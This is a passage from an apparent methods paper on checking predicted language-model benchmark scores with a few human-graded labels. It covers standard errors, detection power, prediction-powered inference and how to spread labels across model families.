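A few labels on one small model are enough to catch errors of this size. The evaluator records the prediction first, then has people grade a random sample of the model's answers. The smallest model is usually the best choice because it differs most from the graded ones. With 50 labels, the standard error of its human score is about 7 points, so the 24-point error in the example would be easy to detect. With 100 labels and a score near 60%, the check has an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 14 points. If the method also predicts each answer's grade, and those predictions have a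 correlation of 0.7 with the human grades, comparing the two answer by answer lowers the detectable error to about 10 points.

These labels are useful even if the prediction fails. Prediction-powered inference can use them to correct the small model's score directly, and adding them to the second stage of the tensor method would let the method learn how much people care about coherence.

Passing the check in one family doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds in another. An evaluator with 100 labels and four families could grade 25 answers from the smallest model in each. This would estimate the average error across the four models about as precisely as 100 labels would estimate the error for one model. If the judge or benchmark scored small models too high in general, the average would reflect that. However, errors in opposite directions could cancel out, and 25 labels would reveal only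 a very large error in a single family.
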